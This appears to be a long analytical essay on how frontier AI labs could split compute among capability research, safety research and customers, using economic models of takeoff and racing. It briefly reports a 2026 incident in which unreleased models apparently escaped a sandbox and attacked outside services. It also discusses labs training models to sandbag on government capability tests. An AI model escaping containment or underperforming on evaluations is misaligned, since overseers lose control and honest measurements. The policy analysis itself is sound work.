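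The assumption that capability research stops is harder to accept. It makes sense for a regulator who still controls the lab, because in the model, once the endpoint is reached, the danger is over and more research would achieve nothing. A lab with rivals would probably continue its research. If it kept more than about a third of its compute in research, customers would receive less than 63.5%, and under the model's rule some of the extra safety compute should come from research. But if the continued research produced still better models, delay would postpone those too, so customers would lose more from it.

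Gan tests a version in which customers' share of compute returns to 45% after the takeoff, even though they could use more. In this version, the best policy that changes shares once cuts research to almost nothing halfway through the takeoff, gives customers 93% of compute and reduces the chance of a catastrophe to 38.6%. Customers get better service just before the takeoff ends than just after it, so the benefit to them offsets part of the loss from delay. Gan rejects the gain as spurious, which is fair, since the regulator could give customers those chips after the takeoff too. The result also shows how strongly an assumption about what happens after the takeoff can affect the best policy during it.

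### How much customers can pay

Each further cut to customers' compute hurts them more than the last, so beyond some point capability research should give up compute too, even if safety work could use every chip taken from customers. Gan puts that point where customers have lost about 30% of the value of their service. They then have 22% of compute, and safety has 28%.

A lab could therefore reach the 25% safety share that ptd proposes by taking compute only from customers, though it would be close to the limit. Beyond that limit, capability research also begins to lose compute, but slowly. The best constant split still leaves 48.3% of compute in capability research if customers may lose 34.5% of the value of their service, and 37.7% if they may lose 69%.

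### When research already has most of the compute

The starting shares of 50%, 5% and 45% are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on the research share. If capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, some of the extra safety compute should come from it, even if freed chips can serve customers. If it starts with less than 42%, the extra compute should come from customers, even if they can't use the freed chips. The 64% is research's share during the takeoff, and it is close to the 63.5% threshold for customers' share afterwards only by coincidence.

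The reversal happens partly because one percentage point of compute is a smaller proportion of a large research budget. Taking a point from a 65% research share delays the end of the takeoff by 0.09 months, compared with 0.11 months for a 50% share. Customers also start with only 30% of compute in this case, so each point is worth more to them.

Other assumptions can also reverse the answer. In the table below, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers whenever the threshold is higher than the share customers would receive after the takeoff. If the threshold is above 100%, this is true however much compute customers could use.

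| Assumption | Threshold | Cheaper source if freed chips can serve customers | Cheaper source if they can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% | Customers | Research |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research | Research |
| Research starts with 35% | 46.6% | Customers | Customers |
| Pace responds weakly to compute ($\varepsilon = 0.3$) | 98.2% | Research | Research |
| Pace is proportional to compute ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 41.1% | Customers | Customers |
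| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no compute | 116.0% | Research | Research |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers | Customers |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 60.9% | Customers | Research |

The length of the takeoff hardly affects whether the compute should come from customers or from capability research. In a longer takeoff, each cut to research causes a longer delay, but customers whose compute goes to safety also go without it for longer.

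Gan applies the rule to Anthropic and concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because the company's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. However, the 73% includes serving people who use Claude for free, who are also customers. Excluding them leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's estimate. If 6% of that went to safety, about 62% remains, just below the 64% at which the answer changes. The true figure for capability research could be higher or lower, so the accounts aren't enough to determine where Anthropic's extra safety compute should come from. OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025 falls between 42% and 64%, where the answer depends on whether customers could use the freed chips.

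Anthropic has a queue of customers, which suggests that it values research above the sales it loses, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. Gan argues that a regulator who also worries about catastrophes should therefore trim research before rationing customers any further. The argument is reasonable but doesn't come from the model, in which the lab has no goals of its own. The queue also supports the opposite conclusion, because waiting customers would probably use freed chips as soon as they could get them. Under the model's baseline assumptions, that is a reason to take compute from customers and finish on time.

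### How much customers value the last chip

The square root in the formula for customer services is a modeling choice, and the result is very sensitive to it. The general form for the value of service is $Q^{\eta}$, where $Q$ is compute adjusted for model quality, and the baseline uses $\eta = 0.5$. Lowering $\eta$ to 0.25 raises the threshold to 240%, and the extra safety compute should then come from research in every case, while raising $\eta$ to 0.75 lowers the threshold to 43%, and the compute should come from customers in every case. With a lower $\eta$, the value of extra compute diminishes faster, so a cut hurts customers more as their share shrinks, and the extra chips they would receive after the takeoff are worth less.

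Evidence about prices could in principle show which value of $\eta$ is right. If the price reflects the value of the last unit sold, the price elasticity of demand equals $1/(1-\eta)$. Gan's square root ($\eta = 1/2$) then corresponds to an elasticity of 2, meaning customers would buy 2% less after a 1% price increase.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated the elasticity using 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models. Several companies often run the same open-source model at different prices, so comparing them largely controls for model quality. The preferred estimates were 1.08 and 1.11, which imply an $\eta$ of roughly 0.1. At that value Gan's threshold is 59,989%, so the extra safety compute should come from capability research, regardless of what customers could do with the freed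 chips.

But the estimates don't fit the question well. The data cover open-source models, which are far cheaper than the closed models that most frontier labs sell. OpenRouter's software also picks a provider for some customers, partly by price, so part of the response to price may come from the software rather than from customers' decisions. Customers can also switch to another provider of the same model, but they would have fewer alternatives if a rule took compute from customers at every lab. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller, which would strengthen the case for taking compute from research.

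These estimates, however, measure responses to day-to-day price changes. Customers would respond more strongly over a takeoff lasting a year and a half, because a company may need months to decide whether to build a product around a model. If the long-run elasticity were 2, the baseline would be right, and customers would have to respond about twice as strongly as that before the extra compute should come from them in every case. The available estimates therefore favor taking compute from research, but they are weak evidence because they measure the wrong market over too short a period.

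### The assumed risks

The starting risk of 75% comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers it "for the sake of example". The same example includes an 18-month takeoff and a risk of about 40% under a policy in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government enforces a ceiling while the US stays ahead of China. Gan works out how productive safety research is by assuming that a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff would also lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The productivity of safety research in Gan's model is therefore based on an illustrative number for a different policy.

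The benefit varies a good deal with this number. The customer-funded policy would leave a 51.7% chance of catastrophe if the pause lowered the risk to 30%, and a 62.9% chance if the pause lowered it only to 50%. The threshold still stays between 62% and 64.5%, because a change in the productivity of safety research affects both sources of compute similarly unless the change is very large.

The starting risk doesn't affect the threshold. Someone who thinks the danger is 5% instead of 75% can scale the hazard down everywhere, and a point of compute taken from research still removes 25% more of it than a point taken from customers. The policy of taking compute from customers then lowers the risk from 5% to 3.1%. Someone with this view might reasonably decide that such a small reduction isn't worth 11.5% of customers' service, but how much safety research to do is a separate question from where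 its compute should come from.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because AI that is still under control by then can help align its successors. If the danger continued from its final level and declined only as safety knowledge grew, the chance of catastrophe under almost the same customer-funded policy would be above 99%, but the threshold would rise only to 65.8%. So the comparison between customers and research is much more reliable than any of the probabilities, although it still depends on the research share and on how customers value compute.

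### Safety research that speeds up capabilities

Most of these results assume that safety research does not also advance capabilities. In some tests, Gan counts each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability research. The AI Futures Project uses the same ratio, treating a 25% safety share as adding the equivalent of 5% to capability research. Neither figure comes from a measurement.

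Spillover matters most when a regulator has to choose a constant split before knowing how well safety research works. Gan considers 13 versions of the safety technology, which differ in productivity, in how useful old knowledge is for new models, and in whether the danger continues after the takeoff. In the ten versions without spillover, the risk under the chosen split is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best constant split. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points if freed chips can serve customers.

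Only a small part of this gap comes from extra danger. In the simplest case, spillover raises the risk under the chosen split from 58.1% to 58.7%. The larger part comes from a missed chance to reduce risk. Spillover means safety research also speeds up capabilities, so customers get better models sooner and lose less service than the regulator allows. A regulator who had known this could have used the rest of that allowance for more safety research and brought the risk down to about 53%.

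Spillover also lets a lab take some of the extra safety compute from capability research without delaying its models. Suppose a lab wants to raise its safety share from 5% to 15%, and each unit of safety compute advances capabilities a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. The extra 10 points of safety compute then advance capabilities as much as 2 points of capability research. The lab could take 2 points from capability research and 8 from customers and still release its models on their original dates.

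## Should the safety share rise as models become more dangerous?

A lab could keep safety's share of its compute constant throughout the takeoff period or change it as its models improve. In Gan's model, the best share starts high and falls, although many people would expect it to rise with the danger. This result depends largely on the assumption that safety research done early still helps later.

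### Why later work might be worth more

Stronger models should make better safety researchers, so a lab might learn more about safety per chip-hour by waiting for them. But it can't store chip-hours, so waiting means letting customers use the compute now and taking more of it from them later.

Stronger models also give researchers more to study, including behavior that weaker models can't attempt. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes an incident in July 2026 in which several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to escape from a sandbox, an isolated test environment. They took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

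The AI Futures Project also argues that extra time is most valuable late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and AI can help most with alignment and governance. It criticizes rules that limit capability research to a constant percentage of compute, because most of the extra time they provide comes while capabilities are still relatively low.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same basic model, includes an example of how large this effect can be. A lab cuts capability research from 50% to 7.7% of its compute, which extends the takeoff period from 18 months to 30. By the paper's equations, about 11 of the 12 extra months pass before capability has covered half its range. The lab starts at 39% of its original pace, but its stock of chips keeps growing, so by the end it moves at 78% of the pace it would have had at the same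 capability level without the cut.

This is an argument about when to slow capability research. A lab can also raise its safety share by taking compute from customers, without slowing that research.

### Why early work might be worth more

Gan examines how the ratio of safety compute $s$ to customer compute $i$ should change along the best path. Where the regulator is free to adjust both, the ratio changes at the rate

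$$2\left(g_\sigma-\frac{\lambda}{A}+r\right)-\left(G+\mu\dot F\right)$$

As before, $\lambda$ is the current hazard and $r$ is the discount rate on future services. The total hazard still ahead is $A$. Safety productivity grows at rate $g_\sigma$, compute at rate $G$, and model quality at rate $\mu\dot F$.

The term $\lambda/A$ favors early work because knowledge gained in the first month protects people for the whole takeoff period, while knowledge gained in the last month protects them only briefly. The terms $G$ and $\mu\dot F$ also favor early work. The lab has fewer chips and weaker models at the start, so customers lose less service when it cuts their share of compute by a percentage point. Only discounting favors later work, and its effect is small. If safety productivity stays constant, the ratio falls by at least 10.5% a month.

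Gan's simplest front-loaded rule gives safety 25.8% of all compute until capability has covered 30% of its range, then 5%. The rule reduces only customer service, so no model arrives late. The chance of catastrophe is 52.1%, compared with 57.7% for a constant 14.8% safety share that reduces customer service by the same amount. A twelve-step rule initially gives safety more than a third of compute but lowers the risk only to 51.0%, so a single well-timed change achieves most of the reduction.

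The rule's "early" period covers most of the 18 months. Capability doesn't pass the 30% mark until about month 12, because progress is slow at first and very fast at the end. By then the front-loaded rule has produced enough knowledge to remove 82% of the hazard, compared with 76% under the constant share. It is still slightly ahead at month 18, because customers lose less by giving up compute early and the lab can therefore use more of it.

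In the model, front-loading raises safety's share from 5% to 25.8% on the first day, and the only penalty for growing so fast is the square root in the learning formula. A real safety team would need research questions, working code and people to check the agents' results before it could make good use of five times as much compute.

### How fast safety research would have to improve

The ratio can rise only if safety productivity grows by more than 5.5% a month. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it must also grow more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period. Meeting both conditions isn't enough, because the increase must also outweigh the $\lambda/A$ term. With the hazards and pace of Gan's full-speed path, productivity would have to rise roughly fifteenfold for the ratio to rise at any point.

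The table compares three schedules that take the same amount of service away from customers. Gan reports the first two risks in the top row, and the others come from the same equations with different assumptions. The schedules that change do so at the 30% mark, and capability research keeps half of all compute.

| Assumption about safety research | 25.8% safety, then 5% | 14.8% throughout | 5% safety, then 21.4% |
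|---|---|---|---|
| Constant productivity | 52% | 58% | 69% |
| Productivity triples | 38% | 41% | 52% |
| Productivity grows tenfold | 22% | 24% | 31% |
| Learning also grows with the stock of chips | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Productivity triples, but early knowledge loses half its value | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The rising schedule has the highest risk in every row. Front-loading's advantage over a constant share is much less robust, since it nearly disappears when early knowledge loses half its value by the end of the takeoff period. A lab that doubts its methods will work on later models therefore has little reason to prefer a falling share to a constant one, but it should still avoid a rising one.

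In the fourth row, the part of learning that uses compute grows with the square root of the lab's total chip stock. In the baseline, a 5% safety share produces the same amount of learning per month even if the lab has eight times as many chips. The baseline makes sense if safety experiments have to grow along with the models. If researchers can learn a lot from small models, the absolute number of chips matters more, and a given share produces more knowledge later, when the lab has more chips.

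Two other assumptions favor early safety work. First, Gan assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period, so safety knowledge gained late has little danger left to reduce. If the danger continued, the ratio would fall more slowly, but it would still fall if productivity is constant. Second, Gan gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, apart from discounting. In growth models by the economists Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, people value extra consumption less as they get richer, and the best policy shifts resources toward safety over time. If customers would hardly miss some of their service once AI is everywhere, a rising safety share would look better than it does in the table.

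### Evidence on productivity and fading

Growth of 5.5% a month means doubling in a little over a year, and AI capabilities have grown faster than that. The Institute for Progress writes that the length of software tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months over the long run, or about 10% growth a month. If safety productivity grew equally fast, it would rise sixfold in 18 months, which would meet both of Gan's minimum conditions but fall well short of fifteenfold.

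Task length is a poor measure of safety productivity, however. Anthropic's agents made far more progress than human researchers on problems with a clear score, so automation has probably raised productivity greatly for that kind of work. It may have done much less for research that people struggle to judge. Gan measures productivity by how much the research reduces the chance of catastrophe, and Gan's companion paper acknowledges that nobody has measured safety research this way.

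The evidence is also mixed on whether early safety research still applies to later models. The method that Anthropic tried on a production model after its April experiment made no clear difference, while the best methods from the August study carried over to somewhat larger models. A takeoff would change models far more than either of these steps did, so neither result shows how much of today's safety research would still apply by the end of one.

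### When extra time helps

Gan also tests when a lab should pause capability research to gain time for safety. The lab keeps running its current model during a pause, and late in the takeoff period that model is dangerous. With safety at its usual 5% share, pausing for an extra month lowers total risk only before month 15.9. That point is well into the final three months, which account for about three quarters of the danger.

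A year-long pause works best at the start if safety productivity is constant and knowledge keeps its value. If productivity triples and early knowledge loses half its value, the best start moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8. The gain is small for a policy that depends on choosing the right month in advance.

Late delay does better in some of the ten versions of the safety technology that Gan tries. A monthly risk ceiling, which slows the lab mostly near the end, can raise the chance of catastrophe by up to 24 points or lower it by up to 74, depending on the version. Rules that move compute into safety early lower it in every version. Late delay does better when safety research becomes more productive as models or the stock of chips grow, or when the danger outlasts the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project's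 preference for late delay is reasonable for someone who expects those conditions, but riskier if they don't hold.

### Learn first, then replay

The most extreme form of front-loading in Gan's companion paper is *learn-then-replay*. For twelve months the lab puts all its compute into safety research and makes no capability progress. It then follows its original development path one year late.

By the second phase, the lab's stock of chips has quadrupled. Following the original path still takes the same number of chips, but that is now 12.5% of the lab's compute instead of 50%. The remaining 87.5% goes to safety, and customers get no compute until the takeoff period ends at month 30.

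Gan designed this policy to meet two constraints. The hazard must stay below about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies, and no level of capability may arrive more than twelve months late. Running the final model without any safety knowledge would create about 57 times the permitted hazard, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With every chip in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 of the 30 months it has before the deadline.

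If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises. Learn-then-replay can keep them if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether some other policy would work. Under learn-then-replay, the chance of catastrophe is 8% at 0.69 times the assumed productivity and 2% at the full assumed productivity, compared with 75% in the baseline without a slowdown.

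Customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years and all of it over the first two. A regulator who is confident that productivity is at least as high as Gan assumes can choose a milder version, with 7.5 months of learning. Afterwards, research gets 21% of compute, safety 40% and customers 39%. Under this version, customers lose 4.1% of the value of their services over five years and about half of it over the first two, and an 8% chance of catastrophe remains.

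Both versions depend on early knowledge staying useful as capability rises. If half of it loses its value, the policy needs more productive research than Gan assumes. Both also assume that compute will keep growing. Anthropic owes nearly $70 billion for compute within twelve months, so a lab in its position could hardly keep quadrupling its chips each year without customers to pay for them. A government might cover the cost, but otherwise a private lab couldn't carry out the full version of the plan.

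### What should trigger a change

A schedule also needs a rule for when the next stage begins. A calendar date is easy to check and hard to dispute, but nobody knows which date to choose. Members of the AI Futures Project have median estimates from 2027 to 2030 for the Automated Coder, the AI that fully automates software engineering and marks the start of the takeoff period. A stage set to begin in January 2029 could start two years late or more than a year early.

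If the safety share is tied to capability scores, it rises as models improve rather than on fixed dates. ptd's proposal asks for 25% once models reach 205 on Epoch AI's index. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure both internal and released models, ideally with some private tests, and adjust the required shares in response. A lab might train its models to do badly on those tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks and having AI reviewers search the lab's research for signs of sandbagging.

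Automation levels are closer to what starts a takeoff, but measuring them takes judgment. The AI Futures Project defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI, and no company is likely to test that. Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research Claude leads are easier to use, but Anthropic makes them itself. The share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so a threshold of 50% might leave very little warning.

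Incidents are the most direct evidence that a lab has lost control of a model, and they are hard to dismiss. But a lab with better monitoring finds more of them, so an incident trigger can penalize the lab that monitors most closely, and it gives labs a reason not to report them. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the July escape. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

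The Institute for Progress proposes a broader "if-then" rule. Experts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a lab passed a threshold, it would face incentives to move people and compute out of that research and into serving customers, building applications, making models safer or preparing society for their effects. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could still agree on the rule, because those who expect slow progress also expect that the rule will never apply.

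The proposal leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. It asks the center to develop guidelines that would include them, along with plans for moving researchers and compute while keeping the companies commercially viable. Passing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a move. A lab could also satisfy the rule by giving all the freed compute to customers, which would slow capability research but add nothing to safety research.

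Several labs have published safety frameworks for managing severe risks, but it is unclear whether any of these commits a set amount of compute to safety at a given threshold. According to the Institute for Progress, governments and frontier companies have neither specified nor agreed on guidelines for very rapid progress driven by automated research. In the Astra episode in August, most of the training compute that OpenAI took from Astra-class models went to other models, which suggests what can happen without a rule about resources.

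### A possible schedule and its weak points

The evidence supports raising the safety share before the takeoff period and lowering it later only if the safety research has worked. The schedule below applies this to a hypothetical lab that now gives safety 5% of its total compute.

| Stage | When it begins | Safety share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Now | 10% |
| High share | At the first of four triggers | 25% |
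| Reduced share | When outside assessors agree that earlier methods still work on the newest model | 10% |

The four triggers are a capability score expected about a year before the Automated Coder, AI leading half of the lab's research, a model escaping and attacking an outside system, and January 1, 2028. Preparation gives the safety team time to hire and to develop experiments that can use more compute. The last stage depends on evidence because front-loading loses most of its advantage if early knowledge fades.

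A lab could delay the high share in several ways. It might withhold its strongest unfinished model from testing, or rate research that AI leads as research in which AI collaborates. It might also run its largest capability experiments just before the score reaches the threshold and use the results afterwards. The AI Futures Project raises a similar concern that companies could generate training data before a pause and use it later. Raising the share at the first of four triggers makes delay harder, because a lab would have to avoid all four, and one is a date, which it can't avoid.

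The schedule could also respond too slowly. Suppose the lab raised safety's share only after the Automated Coder arrived, assessors took three months to confirm its arrival, and the lab took three more to move its chips. In Gan's two-stage rule, safety's share would then rise to 25.8% in month 6 instead of at the start, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 64% instead of 52%. The delay would eliminate about half of the reduction in risk, although customers would also lose less service. The AI Futures Project worries about an even longer delay, in which models pass more dangerous milestones before people agree that the Automated Coder has arrived.

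Reaction time matters even more near the end. In Gan's scenario, a lab could move through the second half of the capability range between two budget meetings if it reassessed its compute budget only once a quarter, as OpenAI did in the Superalignment team's time. The lab should therefore agree on the high safety share in advance and let it take effect automatically, requiring a meeting only to lower it.

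## Can one lab move research to safety without falling behind?

A lab that commits a large share of its compute to safety research still competes with labs that have made no such commitment. If it takes the extra compute from capability research, it will release its models later, and a rival may release comparable ones first.

The delay is fairly short if the lab moves only a little compute. By Gan's delay formula, a lab that cuts capability research from 50% to 40% of its compute finishes an 18-month takeoff period about 1.3 months late. A cut to 45% delays it by about 0.6 months. The delay also depends on when the lab moves the compute, because it has far fewer chips at the start than at the end. Moving ten percentage points for only the first six months would delay the finish by about eight days, while moving them from month 12 onward would delay it by about 18 days.

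A delay of 1.3 months can still mean a large gap in capability, because progress is fastest at the end. If two equal labs start together and only one makes the ten-point cut, that lab will have covered 71% of the capability range when the other has covered all of it.

### How large is a lead?

The median stay at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index is about seven weeks, and a ten-point cut would set a lab back by about four fifths of that time. Open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the frontier by about four months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in raw capabilities by four to eight months.

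How long a model stays at the top of an index doesn't show how far ahead its lab is. Suppose two equally advanced labs take turns releasing a slightly better model every seven weeks. Each model stays at the top for seven weeks, though neither lab is ahead. If the time is counted per model rather than per lab, a lab six months ahead of everyone could produce the same figure by replacing its own best model every seven weeks. The index also leaves out models that outsiders can't test, such as Astra in early August.

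The lag of open models and the US lead over China are both gaps between a leader and followers who can learn from it. The AI Futures Project writes that much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). It therefore estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, which is longer than the present gap.

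One American lab can't use that year by itself. If Anthropic slowed down, OpenAI could pass it, and Chinese companies could distill OpenAI's models instead. Gan's comparison of customers and research doesn't include rivals and instead limits any delay to twelve months. That limit might suit the US as a whole, but it is far too long for a lab with a strong competitor in the same city. Such a lab needs to know its lead over its nearest rival, which none of these figures measures.

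A lead can also shrink during the takeoff period even if the leader never slows down. Suppose two labs have the same amount of compute, doubling every six months, and the leader enters the period four months ahead. Because the rival enters later, it starts with more chips than the leader did. By Gan's equations, the rival finishes only 1.5 months behind.

The table shows how much compute the leader could move out of capability research before the rival drew level at the end. It assumes that the rival keeps half its compute in capability research and that neither lab copies the other.

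| Lead at the start | Lead at the end, both at full speed | Compute the leader can move |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0.6 months | 5 points |
| 4 months | 1.5 months | 12 points |
| 8 months | 3.3 months | 21 points |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 29 points |

A lab that wants to move ten points to safety for the whole period therefore needs to start about 3.4 months ahead, even though the move delays it by only 1.3 months.

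### Why racing labs neglect safety

Economists and AI researchers have built several models of such races. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) has the simplest model of how a lead lets a team be careful. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The teams also have some enmity, $e$, toward each other, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

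Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$ and chooses safety $s$. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below $s-\Delta$, and its expected payoff is then about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is $s(1-e)$. It will leave the leader alone as long as

$$s-\Delta\le s(1-e),\quad\text{or}\quad s\le\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

With maximum enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity is halved, the same team can choose 0.6. A team with no lead takes no precautions.

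Knowing how close the race is can be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when none knows anyone's capability, including its own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result. Labs may compete less if they learn they are far apart, but they may cut corners to win if they learn they are close. Public benchmarks could have either effect.

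The model has only one winner and one moment of danger. A real lab can fall behind with one release and recover with the next, so it has less reason to risk everything on a single one.

A large advantage in compute can do the same work as a lead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe labs that buy compute and divide it between safety, $X_s$, and performance, $X_p$:

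$$s=A\,X_s^{\alpha}\,p^{-\theta},\qquad p=B\,X_p^{\beta}$$

Here $s$ is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster, and $p$ is its performance. The lab's chance of winning equals its share of all labs' total performance. $A$ and $B$ measure how productive the two kinds of work are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measure how quickly their returns diminish. The exponent $\theta$ determines the *safety tax*, the extra resources needed to build a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. When $\theta$ is high, stronger models are much harder to make safe.

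If a lab doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5, the odds fall by 16% when $\theta$ is 1.5 and rise by 19% when $\theta$ is 0.5. Cheaper chips therefore make a race between identical labs more dangerous if $\theta$ is greater than $\alpha/\beta$, and safer if it is smaller.

Jensen and colleagues find that this danger disappears if one lab's compute becomes so cheap that nobody else can compete. That lab can then use its chips for safety without worrying about performance. A smaller advantage can make matters worse, because the rival cuts corners to keep up. Helping the more careful lab also often reduces overall safety if it is only somewhat more careful than its competitor. They checked these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them. The result for a dominant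 lab also assumes that better performance matters only for winning, whereas real customers pay for better models. OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic is nowhere near large enough for that result to apply.

The number of competitors also matters. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects that succeeding would leave it worse off. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hurt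 a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

This could explain why the head of a lab might sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions on building it. It also means that the effect of extra compute depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each can use some of the compute to become safer, but when there are many, it makes the race more dangerous.

### What one month is worth to a lab

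Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the choice for three equal labs in the takeoff period. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds of beating a rival to the prize by nearly 8%.

Suppose three labs each put half of their compute into capability research. If one lab delays its arrival by a month, this reduces its expected payoff by about 2.75%, of which 2.5% comes from worse odds of winning the prize and 0.25% from receiving its money later. The delay also reduces the cumulative hazard at that lab by 8.3 percentage points, but only a third of the industry's hazard arises there, so the chance that everyone survives improves by about 2.75%. The gain and the loss cancel, so the lab has no reason to slow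 down alone. If all three labs waited a month, each would gain the full 8.3% and lose only the 0.25%, because their odds of winning the prize wouldn't change.

Labs race this fast only because they both compete for a prize and share the danger. If arriving early did not help a lab win the prize, each lab would put only 0.33% of its compute into capability research. If each lab still competed for the prize but bore the full danger of its own research, the share would be 3.1%. Labs would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, since none could get ahead. In practice, they would probably publish late and keep some work private, and what they did publish would probably help foreign rivals.

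Gan set the effect of a head start so that racing labs would put 50% of their compute into capability research, so the model explains a pace that was built into it. The results also depend on the assumed 75% risk from a full-speed takeoff. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for Misalignment Risk* (2025) gives the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10% for AI catastrophe, although those don't assume a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is below about 12%, impatience and the shared danger would push labs past 50% even without a prize. Lab leaders who think the danger is small would therefore race for ordinary commercial reasons.

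### Would rivals slow down too?

Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda are fairly optimistic about a lab that moves first. According to UChicago News, if a company can convincingly commit itself to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. A promise that the company can drop at its next quarterly budget is unlikely to convince competitors.

In Gan's model, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals might speed up. They slow down too only if the prize is worth more than $N(N-2)$ times the value a lab has without it, where $N$ is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. With three labs the prize must be worth more than 3 times that value, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. The baseline has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times that value, so rivals do not respond to a small change.

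The other labs do respond to a large cut, but only partly. The table shows what happens when one lab cuts its capability research and the other two choose their best response. The chances of winning the prize come from Gan's formula.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's chance of the prize | Chance of catastrophe | If all three adopt the restrained share |
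|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |

One lab acting alone achieves only 27 to 30% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three labs would bring. The lowest research share, 0.06%, would maximize the three labs' combined payoff, but a lab that adopted it alone would almost certainly lose the prize, and its rivals would keep more than two thirds of their former research share.

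These figures understate what a lab could achieve by moving research compute to safety, because in this version of the model the restrained lab keeps its safety share at 5% and gives the freed compute to customers.

### What the labs did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team without a lead takes no safety precautions. If every lab adopted Anthropic's condition, none would pause when the leading labs were equally advanced, which is when the danger is greatest in that model.

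Both leading labs slowed some of their work later in the year. OpenAI paused some frontier training and says it moved 5 to 10% of its compute to safety. If that figure is a share of all its compute, and half of its compute had been going to research, keeping the shift in place for a whole takeoff period would delay OpenAI by 0.6 to 1.3 months.

A short pause in capability research causes much less delay if it comes early. In Gan's model, stopping this research completely for the first month of the takeoff period delays the end of the period by only about 11 days, whereas a pause in the last month would delay it by the full month.

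Anthropic delayed its next release until January and moved many of its technical staff to safety and security work. Moving staff may slow a lab more than losing some chips would, because experienced pre-training engineers are harder to replace quickly. The reverse may be true if agents can do most of those engineers' work.

Neither company clearly lost ground. Astra scored 169 on Epoch AI's index despite OpenAI's restrictions, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in the third quarter, but the largest staff transfers came later and can't have caused it.

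The available evidence can't show how much progress either company lost through its restraint, because nobody knows how fast it would have advanced otherwise. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is far too imprecise to reveal a delay of a few weeks. The two companies also slowed down within months of each other, so both could have lost time without either falling behind the other. If a lab skipped research in August, the effect might not appear until it releases a model the following year.

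The Astra episode is also a poor test of moving research to safety, because most of the freed compute went to other models. If OpenAI lost little ground, that may be because it did not cut capability research much.

### When restraint is affordable

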